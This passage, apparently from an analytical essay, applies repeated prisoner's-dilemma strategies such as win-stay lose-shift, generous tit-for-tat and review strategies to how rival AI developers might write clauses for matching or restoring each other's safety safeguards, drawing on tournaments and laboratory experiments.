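Contrition works only if both developers agree on who was at fault, but win-stay, lose-shift doesn't need that agreement. A developer using it repeats its last move if the round went well and changes its move if the round went badly. With the usual points, 5 and 3 count as good results and 1 and 0 as bad ones, so the developer keeps its safeguards after a round in which both sides kept or both cut theirs, and cuts them after a round in which only one side cut. The rule is also called Pavlov because, as Kraines and Kraines (1993) describe it, a player using it learns from rewards and penalties much as many animals do.

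### Two rounds of cutting after any error

Two developers that both follow the rule recover from a slip and from a false alarm in the same way.

| Round | B slips in round 1 | A raises a false alarm in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A keeps, B cuts by mistake (0, 5) | Both keep, but A judges that B cut (3, 3) |
| 2 | Both cut (1, 1) | A cuts, B keeps (5, 0) |
| 3 | Both keep (3, 3) | Both cut (1, 1) |
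| 4 | Both keep (3, 3) | Both keep (3, 3) |

After B's slip, A has earned 0 and switches to cutting, while B has earned 5 and cuts again. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to keeping. A false alarm leads to the same two steps one round later. Neither developer has to know what kind of error occurred or who made it.

A, the innocent side, earns 1 point in rounds 1 and 2 instead of the 6 it would have earned without the slip, while B still earns 6. Under contrite tit-for-tat, each would have earned 5.

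Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, write that generous tit-for-tat corrects mistakes less efficiently than win-stay, lose-shift, but this depends on how generous it is. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a slip leads to three cuts, counting the slip itself. Under generous tit-for-tat, which forgives each cut with probability q, it leads to 1/q cuts on average, which is 10 when q is 0.1 and 2.5 when q is 0.4. Generous tit-for-tat therefore repairs a slip with fewer cuts on average when q is above one-third, and a false alarm when q is above one-quarter.

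### What a deliberate cut costs the rival

Suppose both developers follow the rule and B considers a single deliberate cut. B gains T − R in that round. In the next round both cut, so B earns P instead of R (P again stands for the punishment payoff), and after that both keep. The cut doesn't pay as long as

δ(R − P) ≥ T − R.

With the payoffs Axelrod used in his tournaments, both differences are 2, so the condition fails for every δ below 1 and win-stay, lose-shift cannot hold two developers to their safeguards. Strict tit-for-tat needs a δ of only 2/3 at the same payoffs.

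In the additive game the condition becomes δ(b − c) ≥ c, so when δ is close to 1, b must be at least twice c. With δ at 0.95, win-stay, lose-shift deters cuts up to a temptation ratio of about 0.49, while strict tit-for-tat deters them up to 0.95. Tit-for-tat deters more because a rival that wants to restore cooperation must keep its own safeguards while the other side responds. Under win-stay, lose-shift the rival cuts again during the response and saves c a second time, so the response is milder.

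If b is 10 points and the temptation ratio is 0.4, B earns 6 points a round by keeping its safeguards. If B always cuts them, A, following win-stay, lose-shift, keeps its own only every second round, so B averages 5 points and does better by keeping its safeguards. At a ratio of 0.55, keeping them earns B 4.5 points while always cutting still earns 5, so win-stay, lose-shift no longer deters cutting. Generous tit-for-tat works at both ratios if the developers make no mistakes, with a forgiveness limit of 0.58 at the lower ratio and 0.42 at the higher one.

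Win-stay, lose-shift has one advantage over generosity, which is that its threat to respond is easier to believe. A generous developer that observes a cut would often do better to overlook it. Under win-stay, lose-shift, A expects B to cut again, so A would earn less by keeping its safeguards than by responding, and would also delay the return to cooperation. Imhof and colleagues note that for typical payoffs each player does best by following the rule from any point in the game, provided the other does too. This usually isn't true of tit-for-tat.

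Frequent observation errors weaken win-stay, lose-shift considerably. In the earlier example, with 10% false alarms and 20% missed cuts, two developers using it would each keep their safeguards in about 72% of rounds, only slightly more than the 67% under strict tit-for-tat and well below the 90% when both forgive two cuts in five. Both would be below their declared safeguards at the same time in 17% of rounds, compared with 11% under strict tit-for-tat and 1% with that degree of forgiveness.

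The errors also weaken deterrence. If a rival always cuts, A keeps its safeguards in half of all rounds, however many cuts it misses, so the rival still averages 5 points. A rival that follows the rule now averages only about 4.3. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore fails to deter cuts even at a ratio of 0.4, and at these error rates it could deter them only up to a ratio of about 0.30. Generous tit-for-tat still has a limit of 0.40 at the lower ratio and 0.17 at the higher one.

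### Why it did so well in evolutionary models

Given these calculations, the reputation of win-stay, lose-shift looks puzzling. That reputation rests mainly on studies of large populations, in which a strategy must also survive the spread of other strategies.

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation, which generosity won, could not include win-stay, lose-shift, because that strategy depends on a player's own last move as well as its rival's. Their extended simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) used mixed populations of probabilistic strategies, with mutation adding new ones and selection favouring those that scored well. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) likewise finds that, when cooperation costs little, generous tit-for-tat helps cooperation among strategies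 that respond only to the rival's move, while win-stay, lose-shift works best among those that respond to both players' moves.

Results of this kind depend on which mutants happen to appear, as Neill points out, and the population can cycle between strategies. Imhof and colleagues avoided some of that uncertainty by calculating the outcome for a few fixed strategies. In their model, players repeat the game indefinitely and sometimes make a move by mistake. At each step, one player reproduces, with higher scorers more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces a player chosen at random. Occasionally the offspring adopts a different strategy. The calculation gives the share of time the population spends with each strategy when such changes are rare.

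When the only strategies were constant cutting and tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat prevailed in large populations. When players that always keep were added, constant cutting prevailed instead, through the same drift that reduces generosity. Win-stay, lose-shift prevailed over both unconditional strategies if b was more than three times c and scores had only a weak influence on reproduction. With a strong influence, b had to be about 3.6 times c. When tit-for-tat was added to these three strategies, b had to be only twice c.

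When win-stay, lose-shift meets a constant cutter, it loses c/2 a round on average and the cutter gains b/2. A population that already uses the rule can keep cutters out if b − c exceeds b/2, which means b must be more than twice c. For the rule to win from an even split with cutters, b must be more than three times c. Tit-for-tat removes this harder requirement by breaking up populations of cutters first, although it never prevails itself.

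For any payoffs, the basic condition is that R exceeds the average of T and P, which is the deterrence condition with δ = 1. With the usual points, R only equals that average.

Imhof and colleagues also added generous tit-for-tat. This made an exact proof difficult, so they computed the results for a population of 10,000. The next table converts their values of b, with c = 1, into temptation ratios.

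| Temptation ratio | Without generous tit-for-tat | With generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | With generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Constant cutting 97% | Generous 63%, constant cutting 36% | Constant cutting 95% |
| 0.50 | Constant cutting 92% | Generous 67%, constant cutting 30% | Generous 49%, constant cutting 46% |
| 0.40 | Win-stay, lose-shift 97% | Win-stay, lose-shift 94% | Win-stay, lose-shift 93% |
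| 0.33 | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% |

Where temptation is too strong for win-stay, lose-shift, a modest amount of forgiveness can still sustain cooperation much of the time. At a ratio of 0.67, the forgiveness limit is one-third, and constant cutting took over almost completely when q was at that limit. The same happened at a ratio of 0.50 when q was one-half. Both cases support the earlier advice to stay below the limit.

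At a ratio of 0.40 or less, win-stay, lose-shift displaced generosity because it exploits players that always keep. A single error is enough to start it cutting against such a player, and because each cut earns 5 points, it continues until another error occurs. Over a long period with rare errors, it spends half its time exploiting the other player and averages 4 points to the other's 1.5. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread among players using the rule as they can among generous ones. This result depends on noise, because without errors the exploitation would never begin.

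In a safety policy, this would be as serious a defect as the similar protection Neill proposed, because a developer could profit from its own slip and continue it. Kraines and Kraines therefore describe Pavlov as not forgiving, even though it quickly returns to cooperation with other Pavlov players.

The rule also makes a developer too trusting towards a rival that always cuts its safeguards. After each round in which both cut, the developer restores its safeguards, so it keeps them every second round and gets nothing in return. With the usual points, it averages 0.5 a round, while a strict tit-for-tat player gets 1 a round after the first round.

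### What happens when rivals follow other rules?

Wu and Axelrod tested all three remedies in tournaments among strategies that other people had designed. *Coping With Noise* (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, 1996) provides the program for their study, which implements the rules from Axelrod's second tournament. Entrants had written those rules for games without errors. Wu and Axelrod also ran an ecological simulation, in which each strategy's share of the population grows with its score. Weak strategies gradually disappear, so the survivors increasingly have to do well against one another.

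"How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise. When they have, contrite tit-for-tat is even better at restoring cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift, which the paper calls Pavlov, was not robust. The paper tested only errors of execution, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, in which a player wrongly concludes that a rival has defected.

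Pavlov's play against tit-for-tat helps explain its poor showing. After one slip, the two repeat a three-round cycle: the Pavlov player cuts alone, then both cut, then the tit-for-tat player cuts alone. Each averages 2 points per round until another error. According to Imhof and colleagues, the long-run average with rare errors is the same as for two tit-for-tat players, or 2.25 with the usual points.

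Contrition does not help against win-stay, lose-shift either. After a contrite developer cuts its safeguards by mistake, it keeps them in place while its rival responds. That response earns the rival 5 points, so the rival cuts again. The contrite developer sees this second cut as unprovoked and answers it, and the two end up in the same three-round cycle. Developers with different clauses could therefore fail to recover from an error that they would have repaired if they had shared either clause.

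Generosity depends less on what the rival does than win-stay, lose-shift does. In a tournament by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, generous tit-for-tat came second in average score and win-stay, lose-shift came seventh, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*. That result comes from a single field of entrants, and Knight and colleagues used Axelrod's second tournament to show how much the field can matter.

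The order of moves also matters. In the turn-taking game that Neill studied, two Pavlov players cannot recover from an error. They fall into a repeating six-turn cycle and, when errors are very rare, get only half of the possible gain from cooperation. Imhof and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not hold when moves alternate.

Neill proved that, in this game, no strategy with a memory of only two turns can meet all his requirements for success under noise. He therefore designed a longer-memory strategy, Firm Pavlov, which behaves much like contrite tit-for-tat but continues to exploit a rival that has not retaliated against a cut. In four tournaments with 63 strategies, versions with a five-turn memory won every time. After a run of mutual cuts, the best version restored cooperation with a probability of only 0.2 when the error rate was 1%, but always did so when the rate was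 5%. It was therefore more generous when there was more noise, even though the strategy was designed to recover without generosity.

Contrite tit-for-tat did poorly in those four tournaments. Neill attributed this to opponents with short memories and little generosity, since a mistake by a strict tit-for-tat player would leave both players stuck cutting safeguards. Contrite tit-for-tat beat all the other strategies in a different test, which compared how well pairs of strategies compete when their populations mix. It seems to work well in an industry that has widely adopted it, but less reliably for a developer acting alone.

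The next table compares the three strategies when both developers use the same one. It assumes a δ of 0.95 and a single error. The number of cuts after a slip includes the slip itself.

| Strategy | Cuts after a slip | Cuts after a false alarm | Highest temptation ratio deterred without errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.4 | 2.5 on average | 1.5 on average | 0.57 | A rival gains by cutting if q is too high |
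| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | No end until another error | 0.95 | Developers must agree on who was at fault |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 | 0.49 | Continues to exploit a rival that never responds |

### Could a company adopt it?

For a safety policy, the most attractive part of win-stay, lose-shift is that both developers restore their safeguards after a round in which both cut them. They could do this without an admission of fault or an arbiter's ruling. The rule would also give OpenAI's marginal-risk clause a condition for returning to full safeguards, which it lacks.

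But under the rule, a developer also keeps cutting after a round in which it cut and its rival did not. No company is likely to publish such a commitment, and regulators would have good reason to object to it. Without that part, the strategy is called Firm But Fair, and a player cuts only after a round in which it kept its safeguards and its rival cut. Neill shows that when players move at the same time, two Firm But Fair players alternate cutting after an error, as two tit-for-tat players do. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover because the one that slipped cuts again just as the other starts cutting, and after both have cut, both stop. When players move in turn, Firm But Fair recovers and win-stay, lose-shift does not.

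A developer would also have to recognise a bad round. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, explains that the rule relies on an aspiration level, the payoff below which a player treats a round as a failure. For two developers to recover, that level must lie between what they get when both cut safeguards and what they get when both keep them. In the model, players learn their payoff at the end of each round, but a developer that cuts its safeguards sees the savings at once, while the harm may come years later or never.

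Suppose the chance of a serious public incident is 1% a quarter when both developers keep their safeguards and 3% when both cut them. If the developers judged each quarter by whether an incident occurred, 97% of the quarters in which both cut would look like successes. Once both had cut, they would continue cutting for about 33 quarters on average, or more than eight years. A chance incident while both were keeping their safeguards would look like a failure and lead both to cut them.

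Commercial results would be no better as a guide. If both developers cut safeguards, neither gains ground on the other, and both save money. Their accounts could look better that quarter than if both had kept their safeguards, even if the added danger left everyone worse off overall.

A developer could avoid these problems by defining a bad round in terms of conduct, as the calculations above do. It would then have to judge whether its rival had kept its safeguards, and it could judge wrongly. If both developers cut their safeguards and one mistakenly thought the other had kept them, it would continue cutting while the other restored its safeguards, which would delay the recovery by two more rounds.

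## How can a written policy forgive without tossing a coin?

Unlike win-stay, lose-shift, generous tit-for-tat relies on chance. A developer that forgives with probability 0.3 in effect tosses a weighted coin each time it observes a rival cut safeguards. A company is unlikely to publish such a rule, because its board would have to explain why it lowered safeguards after one lapse and not after a similar one. Rivals also couldn't check that the toss was honest, so a company that never meant to respond could keep claiming that the toss had come out for forgiveness. A public lottery would prove that the toss was fair, but it would still leave a safety decision to chance.

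A developer can instead state in its policy which of a rival's safeguard cuts it will overlook. It could wait for a second cut in a row, require stronger evidence, or count cuts over several rounds before deciding whether to respond. But a rival can read the policy too, and then make the cuts the developer has said it will overlook.

### Waiting for a second cut

Tit-for-two-tats responds only after two observed cuts in a row. Game theorists call this kind of waiting "leniency" to distinguish it from returning to cooperation after a response. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports that leniency was common among successful players in laboratory games with noise.

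The rule works well between honest developers. A single false alarm has no effect, and with 10% false alarms and 20% missed cuts, a developer whose rival always keeps its safeguards sees two false alarms in a row about 1% of the time. Two developers using the rule would keep their safeguards in about 99% of rounds, compared with 90% when both forgive two cuts in five at random.

A dishonest rival can cut its safeguards every other round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no errors, it earns 5 points when it cuts them and 3 when it keeps them, so it averages 4 instead of the 3 it would get by always keeping them. The lenient developer's average falls from 3 to 1.5. Each cut gains the rival 2 points and never brings a response, so the plan benefits the rival however much it values the future. Against generous tit-for-tat with q at one-third, the same plan would average exactly 3. If rounds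 are quarters, a rival could operate below its declared safeguards for half of every year.

Observation errors restore only a little deterrence, because a false alarm just before or after a real cut looks like two cuts in a row. In the additive game, with b at 10 points and c at 4, a rival that cuts every other round would average about 7.2 points, compared with 5.9 if it always kept its safeguards. Isolated cuts would stop benefiting the rival only at temptation ratios below about 0.13.

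Tit-for-two-tats, the patient rule, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. He had sent it to prospective contestants as a sample entry, but none of them submitted it, and he concluded that even expert strategists gave too little weight to forgiveness. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came twenty-fourth.

One program that exploited tit-for-two-tats, TESTER, cut on the first move to test the other player. If the other player ever retaliated, TESTER responded by cooperating and played tit-for-tat from then on. Otherwise it cooperated for two moves and then cut every other move. Tit-for-two-tats never saw two cuts in a row, so it cooperated throughout. TESTER came only forty-sixth because many other programs punished it. Such punishment would do little to protect a lenient developer, since a company with a handful of known rivals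 can read each one's policy and test only the tolerant ones.

The rule does not seem to have done better when errors were added to that field. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with 1% noise, Maynard Smith's entry appears to have finished about ten places below tit-for-tat, which had dropped to the middle of the field. They caution that entrants who expected noise might have written different programs.

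Rankings also depend on the tournament's format. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the first tournament's scores to work out every possible two-stage version, with three groups of five and a final between the group winners. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of them. The tournament record is therefore a weak guide to how lenient a developer should be. The exploit is a stronger argument against tit-for-two-tats, because it follows from the rule itself and works whenever at least one rival is willing to use it.

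### Demanding stronger evidence

Tit-for-two-tats treats all observed cuts alike, whether the evidence is a leaked memo or an ambiguous sentence in a report. A policy could instead respond to a single cut, but only if the evidence is strong. Companies find this kind of forgiveness easiest to write down, and OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is an example.

A stricter standard of proof causes fewer false alarms but more missed cuts, and a percentage point of either error lowers the forgiveness limit by the same amount. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe a similar result in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

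Suppose A scores the evidence about B in every round. If B kept its safeguards, the scores follow a bell curve, and if B cut them, the scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. When a score passes a set mark, A judges that B cut its safeguards. The shift is set so that a mark giving 10% false alarms also gives 20% missed cuts, as in the earlier example. The table shows what happens as A moves the mark, with a temptation ratio of 0.4 and a continuation weight of 0.95.

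| False alarms (α) | Missed cuts (β) | Forgiveness limit | Chance of responding to a keep, at the limit | Share of rounds kept if both are at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 0.41 | 8.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.40 | 6.0% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.34 | 3.3% | 94% |
| 2% | 47% | 0.17 | 1.7% | 97% |
| 1% | 58% | None | – | – |

In the fourth row, for example, the limit is 1 − 0.4/(0.95 × 0.51), or 0.17. The limit is highest when the mark is set at the score that a rival that cuts its safeguards and one that keeps them are equally likely to produce. Raising the mark above that point adds more missed cuts than it removes false alarms. In the last row, A misses so many cuts that it could not deter one even if it never forgave.

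Raising the standard lowers the limit, but the developers keep their safeguards more often. Two developers with the 2% standard keep them in 97% of rounds, compared with 90% for two with the 10% standard and more frequent forgiveness by coin toss. Tossing a coin excludes strong and weak evidence equally often, whereas raising the standard excludes the weakest evidence first, which is where most false alarms are. If A raised the standard until the limit reached zero, the rates would be about 1.1% for false alarms and 57% for missed cuts, and two developers that never forgave a proven cut would keep their safeguards in 98% of rounds.

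A high standard of proof can therefore replace the coin toss and work better. But as the earlier example of rigorous confirmation showed, it leaves little room to overlook confirmed cuts as well. The table's last column describes developers exactly at the limit, so the earlier reasons for staying somewhat below it apply here too.

The calculation assumes that A knows how many cuts it misses, but developers know little about this. The rival can also raise that number by cutting safeguards that leave few outward traces, such as internal monitoring. For these safeguards the two curves nearly coincide, so a standard that works for visible cuts would deter almost nothing. In a clause such as Anthropic's, where rivals have to prove their good conduct, a higher standard has the opposite effect.

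### Counting cuts over several rounds

A developer can also improve its evidence by collecting more of it. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considers tax authorities that find unreported income and cannot tell evasion from an innocent oversight. Leniency in a single encounter encourages deliberate evasion. Over repeated encounters, the authorities can compare a taxpayer's record with the rate of honest mistakes and punish only those who exceed that rate by some margin. The margin can shrink as the record grows.

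In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) turned this idea into what he called review strategies. An employer cannot see how hard an agent works, only whether each period's work succeeds, and even a diligent agent sometimes fails. The employer pays the same wage whatever the results for a set number of periods, then counts the successes. The agent passes if the total is at least a diligent agent's expected total, minus a margin of error. If the agent fails, the two return for a while to the worse terms they would have agreed to in a one-time deal, before a new review begins.

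Radner proved that when both sides care enough about the future, such a scheme can come as close as they like to full cooperation without a binding contract, provided the reviews are long. His margin of error grows more slowly than the length of the review, so the shortfall an agent can hide becomes a smaller share of the total as reviews get longer. The chance that a diligent agent fails the review also falls towards zero.

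Suppose a safeguard-matching clause has A review B every 12 rounds, again with 10% false alarms and 20% missed cuts. If B always keeps its safeguards, A will observe an average of 1.2 cuts per review that never happened, so A responds only if it observes four or more. The chance of a wrongful response is 2.6% per review. Under strict tit-for-tat, A would respond wrongly at least once in 72% of 12-round periods.

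B can use the same tolerance to hide deliberate cuts. The next table assumes each cut saves B 4 points. Its last column divides the points saved, without discounting, by the increase in the chance of a response.

| Deliberate cuts in 12 rounds | Chance that A responds | Points B saves | Loss from a response needed to deter this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 7.5% | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 19% | 8 | 48 |
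| 3 | 41% | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 67% | 16 | 25 |
| 5 | 85% | 20 | 24 |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 48 | 49 |

B can hide two cuts about 80% of the time and three cuts slightly more than half the time, but with four it will probably fail the review. A response that took 50 points from B would deter every plan except a single cut, which would still leave B better off. To take that many points, A would have to cut its own safeguards for five rounds while B kept its own, or both would have to cut theirs for more than eight. Deterring the single cut as well would take eight rounds if only A cut, or more than 13 if both did. That would give up a lot of protection to deter one lapse, so a developer that counts cuts will probably have to accept that a careful rival can make one.

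Longer reviews reduce what a rival can hide, as Radner's result implies. Over 48 rounds, A could tolerate nine observed cuts with a 1.9% chance of a wrongful response. B could then cut in about 12% of rounds before the expected number of observed cuts exceeded the tolerance, compared with 21% in a 12-round review.

### The price of a late answer

Reliable evidence takes time to gather, and Radner points out that the more the other side discounts the future, the less a threat of future punishment deters it. With quarterly rounds, a 12-round review lasts three years and a 48-round review lasts 12 years. A rival that cut its safeguards in every round of the shorter review would save 48 points before A responded.

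Discounting also weakens the threat. At a continuation weight of 0.95, a loss that begins in round 13 counts only 54% as much as the same loss beginning in round 1. Even under the most severe response possible, with both developers cutting forever after a failed review, B's expected loss from a single cut in round 1 would be only about 3.2 points, less than the 4 it saved.

A can shorten the delay by responding as soon as it observes the fourth cut. A rival that cut every time would then reach the threshold after five rounds on average, and the chance of a wrongful response over the 12 rounds would stay at 2.6%. This doesn't address a rival that stops at two or three cuts.

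Shorter rounds would help more if they provided new evidence. Twelve weekly checks fit into a quarter, but a developer that reads the same redacted report every week will probably make the same mistake every week. In the extreme case, where A is wrong about B in either every round of a review or none, the chance of a wrongful response is 10% instead of 2.6%, so counting does not reduce the risk. Radner's proof also relies on luck being independent from one period to the next. Mistakes about a rival's safeguards often won't be independent, since they come from a persistent misreading or from a supplier's error that affects many tests at once.

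A fixed review period can also weaken the incentive to comply near its end. Radner notes that an agent who has already met the quota, or has fallen too far behind to pass, has no reason to make an effort for the rest of the review. In the 12-round example, an honest B would reach the last three rounds with no observed cuts about 39% of the time. If B knew its count was zero, it could cut in all three without risk, because the count could not go above three. If A waited until the review to respond, a rival already over the limit would have nothing to lose by cutting until then.

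Radner suggests rewarding agents for results above the quota and making the penalty longer the further they fall short. A clause could adopt the second idea fairly easily, with one round of response for four observed cuts, two for five, and so on. This would give a rival that had passed the threshold a reason to stop there, but it would do little to deter one with a clean record. To deter that rival too, A could review the latest 12 rounds in every round, so that a cut stayed on the record for three years whenever it took place. But overlapping reviews give false alarms more chances to add up, so A would need a slightly higher tolerance to keep wrongful responses as rare as before.

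### Should rivals know the threshold?

A developer whose clause sets a numerical tolerance has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing it reassures a cautious rival. If B knows that A ignores up to three observed cuts in 12 rounds, B can admit a slip without expecting an immediate response, and it has no reason to cut first for fear that A has misread something. But an opportunistic rival also learns that it can make about two cuts in every review without triggering a response.

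If A keeps its threshold secret, a lenient policy can deter like a strict one. Suppose A responds at four observed cuts, but B thinks a threshold of two is equally likely. B would then expect a single cut to raise the chance of a response by about 16 percentage points instead of 5. A response that took 25 points from B would be enough to deter it, rather than the 80 needed if B knew the threshold. A would still respond wrongly in only 2.6% of reviews, because its real threshold is four.

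This works only while B remains uncertain, and a rival can learn by experiment. TRANQUILIZER, another program in Axelrod's second tournament, cooperated for the first dozen or two moves, then defected once without provocation. If the other player didn't retaliate, TRANQUILIZER defected more often. As long as it was averaging at least 2.25 points a move, it never defected twice in a row or more than a quarter of the time. An AI developer could test an undisclosed threshold the same way, starting with a small lapse that it could explain as an accident.

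Outsiders can't check a secret threshold, so a company could claim to have one when it has none. It could then forgive everything, or decide after seeing the evidence whether a response would suit it commercially. A rival could not tell whether the company was applying a rule or cutting safeguards without cause, and might retaliate. Contrition would be harder too, because a developer can hardly promise to accept a justified response when it doesn't know what would justify one. A secret threshold also lacks the clarity that helped tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments.

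Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic puts a number on the evidence its clause requires, so both have something close to an undisclosed threshold. They probably left the number out more because it is hard to specify than to keep rivals guessing, but rivals face the same uncertainty either way.

A developer could also publish the threshold but keep the running count secret, perhaps by having an outside auditor hold the count and announce only whether B had passed. With three rounds to go, B would not know whether its record was clean, so it could not safely relax. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024), in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, show that withholding feedback on past performance allows more good outcomes in relationships of this kind. They find that the advantage is small, in that as the players become more patient, the loss compared with full cooperation shrinks at the same rate whether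 or not they receive feedback.

A developer has to weigh that modest gain against the mistakes that a secret count would leave uncorrected. If B had seen that the auditor had recorded two cuts that never happened, it could have produced evidence and cleared its record before a third and a fourth brought a response. Losing that chance is serious when false alarms are common, and more so when they come from a misreading that will recur in every round unless it is corrected. Publishing both the threshold and each entry in the count gives an opportunist more information to exploit, but it also turns private judgements into signals that all parties can see.

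## Do people forgive more when information is poor, and does it pay?

In theory, poor information about a rival makes forgiveness more useful but lowers the limit on how much a developer can safely forgive. In laboratory experiments, people tend to forgive more when they know that mistakes happen, and this usually benefits them if cooperation is worth much more than it costs.

### Slow to anger

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds, equivalent to two years of quarterly decisions. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight, and the players knew this rate. They learned when the computer had reversed their own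 move, but they saw only the other player's final move, not the intended one.

These errors are slips, which can change either player's move, so the forgiveness limit becomes 1 − c/[bδ(1 − 2e)], where e is the slip rate. The table compares this calculated limit with what people did in the last four games of each session.

| Benefit ÷ cost (b/c) | Forgiveness limit | Let a first defection pass | Cooperated again after punishing | Cooperation overall | Best-earning strategy in use |
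|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | Under 30% | 15% | 32% | Always defect |
| 2 | 0.24 | 63% | 18% | 49% | Defect for good after two rounds in a row with a defection |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 67% | 33% | 61% | Defect twice after two defections in a row |
| 4 | 0.62 | 66% | 32% | 59% | Tit-for-two-tats |

Leniency more than doubled once the payoffs could support cooperation, then barely changed while the limit on forgiveness rose from 0.24 to 0.62. People seem to have noticed whether cooperation was worthwhile, but not how much forgiveness the payoffs allowed. The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, since many players who let a first defection pass would have retaliated after a second.

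Noise clearly made people more lenient. At the highest benefit, 42% let a first defection pass when the computer reversed no moves, compared with 77% when it reversed one move in 16 and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Fudenberg and colleagues found the drop at the higher error rate surprising. In a questionnaire afterwards, many players said they had assumed a first defection was an error. Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency, because players who gave more money away in a separate task were no more lenient.

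People also want stronger evidence before they punish when that evidence is less reliable. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) gave players a signal that could take any value, so bad news could vary in severity. As noise increased, players waited for a worse signal before punishing and resumed cooperation after a less favorable one, but their earnings still fell.

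### What the lenient players earned

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each strategy against the mix of strategies people had actually used. At the highest benefit, tit-for-two-tats scored 29.7 points a game and ordinary tit-for-tat 29.0, so waiting for a second defection added only about 2%. A player that defected forever after the first defection scored 24.0, or 19% less than tit-for-two-tats, but one that waited for three consecutive rounds with a defection before defecting forever scored 29.2. In games this short, a player could do well by being slow to start punishing or quick to stop, and did much worse only if it punished quickly and kept punishing.

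Leniency did poorly when cooperation was worth little. When the benefit of cooperating was 1.5 times the cost, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 1.5 points a game, compared with 3.7 for constant defection. The case for leniency therefore depends on the ratio of benefit to cost.

At the highest benefit, win-stay, lose-shift would have earned 25.4 points, and two players using it would have had no reason to switch strategies, yet there was no sign that anyone used it. Fudenberg and colleagues did not include contrite tit-for-tat among the 20 strategies they looked for, although players knew about their own slips and could have used it.

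Almost a quarter of players at the highest benefit always defected, which earned them 29% less than tit-for-two-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players cooperated too rarely to learn what cooperation would earn them. A developer that cuts its safeguards in advance because it assumes its rivals are cutting theirs would also struggle to learn that it was wrong.

Hardly anyone exploited the lenient players. At the two higher benefit levels, defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any cooperative strategy, but nobody appears to have tried it. Nobody used the strategy that defeats tit-for-two-tats either, which is to defect every other round.

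This is only mildly reassuring, because people can find such openings when they have time. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an experiment in which 41 West German adolescents played three 100-round games against a computer that copied their last move only some of the time. In theory, they should have cooperated against one of its two copying rates and defected against the other, and their cooperation varied in that direction. An AI developer has fewer rounds than these players, but it can read its rivals' policies and pay analysts to look for weaknesses.

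### Mistakes that only one side sees

The Harvard players always agreed on what each of them had done. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also tested false alarms and missed cuts. In one version of their game, players saw each other's moves accurately. In the other two versions, each player received a signal about the other's move that was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in one of these versions, and each saw only their own in the other. The benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost, and games continued with probability 0.9.

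The table gives results for the 206 players in the 2015 working paper by Aoyagi and colleagues. Its last two rows concern responsiveness, or how much more likely a player is to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one. Under generous tit-for-tat, responsiveness is 1 − q. The other player benefits from cooperating only if responsiveness is at least c/[bδ(1 − α − β)], the same condition that sets the forgiveness limit.

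| | Accurate information | Noisy, both see both signals | Noisy, each sees only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the last four games | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Responsiveness needed to make cooperation pay | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average responsiveness | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

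People cooperated at least as much with noisy information as with accurate information, even when each player saw only their own signal. They did so partly by being lenient. Aoyagi and colleagues explain why leniency makes sense when signals are private. If A believes that B is cooperating, a bad signal is probably false. B doesn't know that A received it, so if A ignores it, both will probably keep cooperating.

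In theory, deterring defection takes a stronger response when signals are less accurate, but the players responded more weakly. Their average response to the latest signal was strong enough to deter defection when information was accurate. It was too weak in both versions with noisy information, so in the terms of a clause, they forgave more than the limit there. This measure probably understates the real deterrent, because many players also reacted to earlier signals. It also depends on which rounds are included. But Aoyagi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which people likewise responded less to less accurate signals.

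Making signals public may matter most when the temptation to defect is strong. *Private Monitoring Revisited* reports that people were more likely to cooperate when signals were public than when they were private, but only when cooperation brought little benefit relative to its cost. For developers, published findings about safeguards are therefore most useful where forgiveness alone is least likely to sustain cooperation.

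### Keeping a tally

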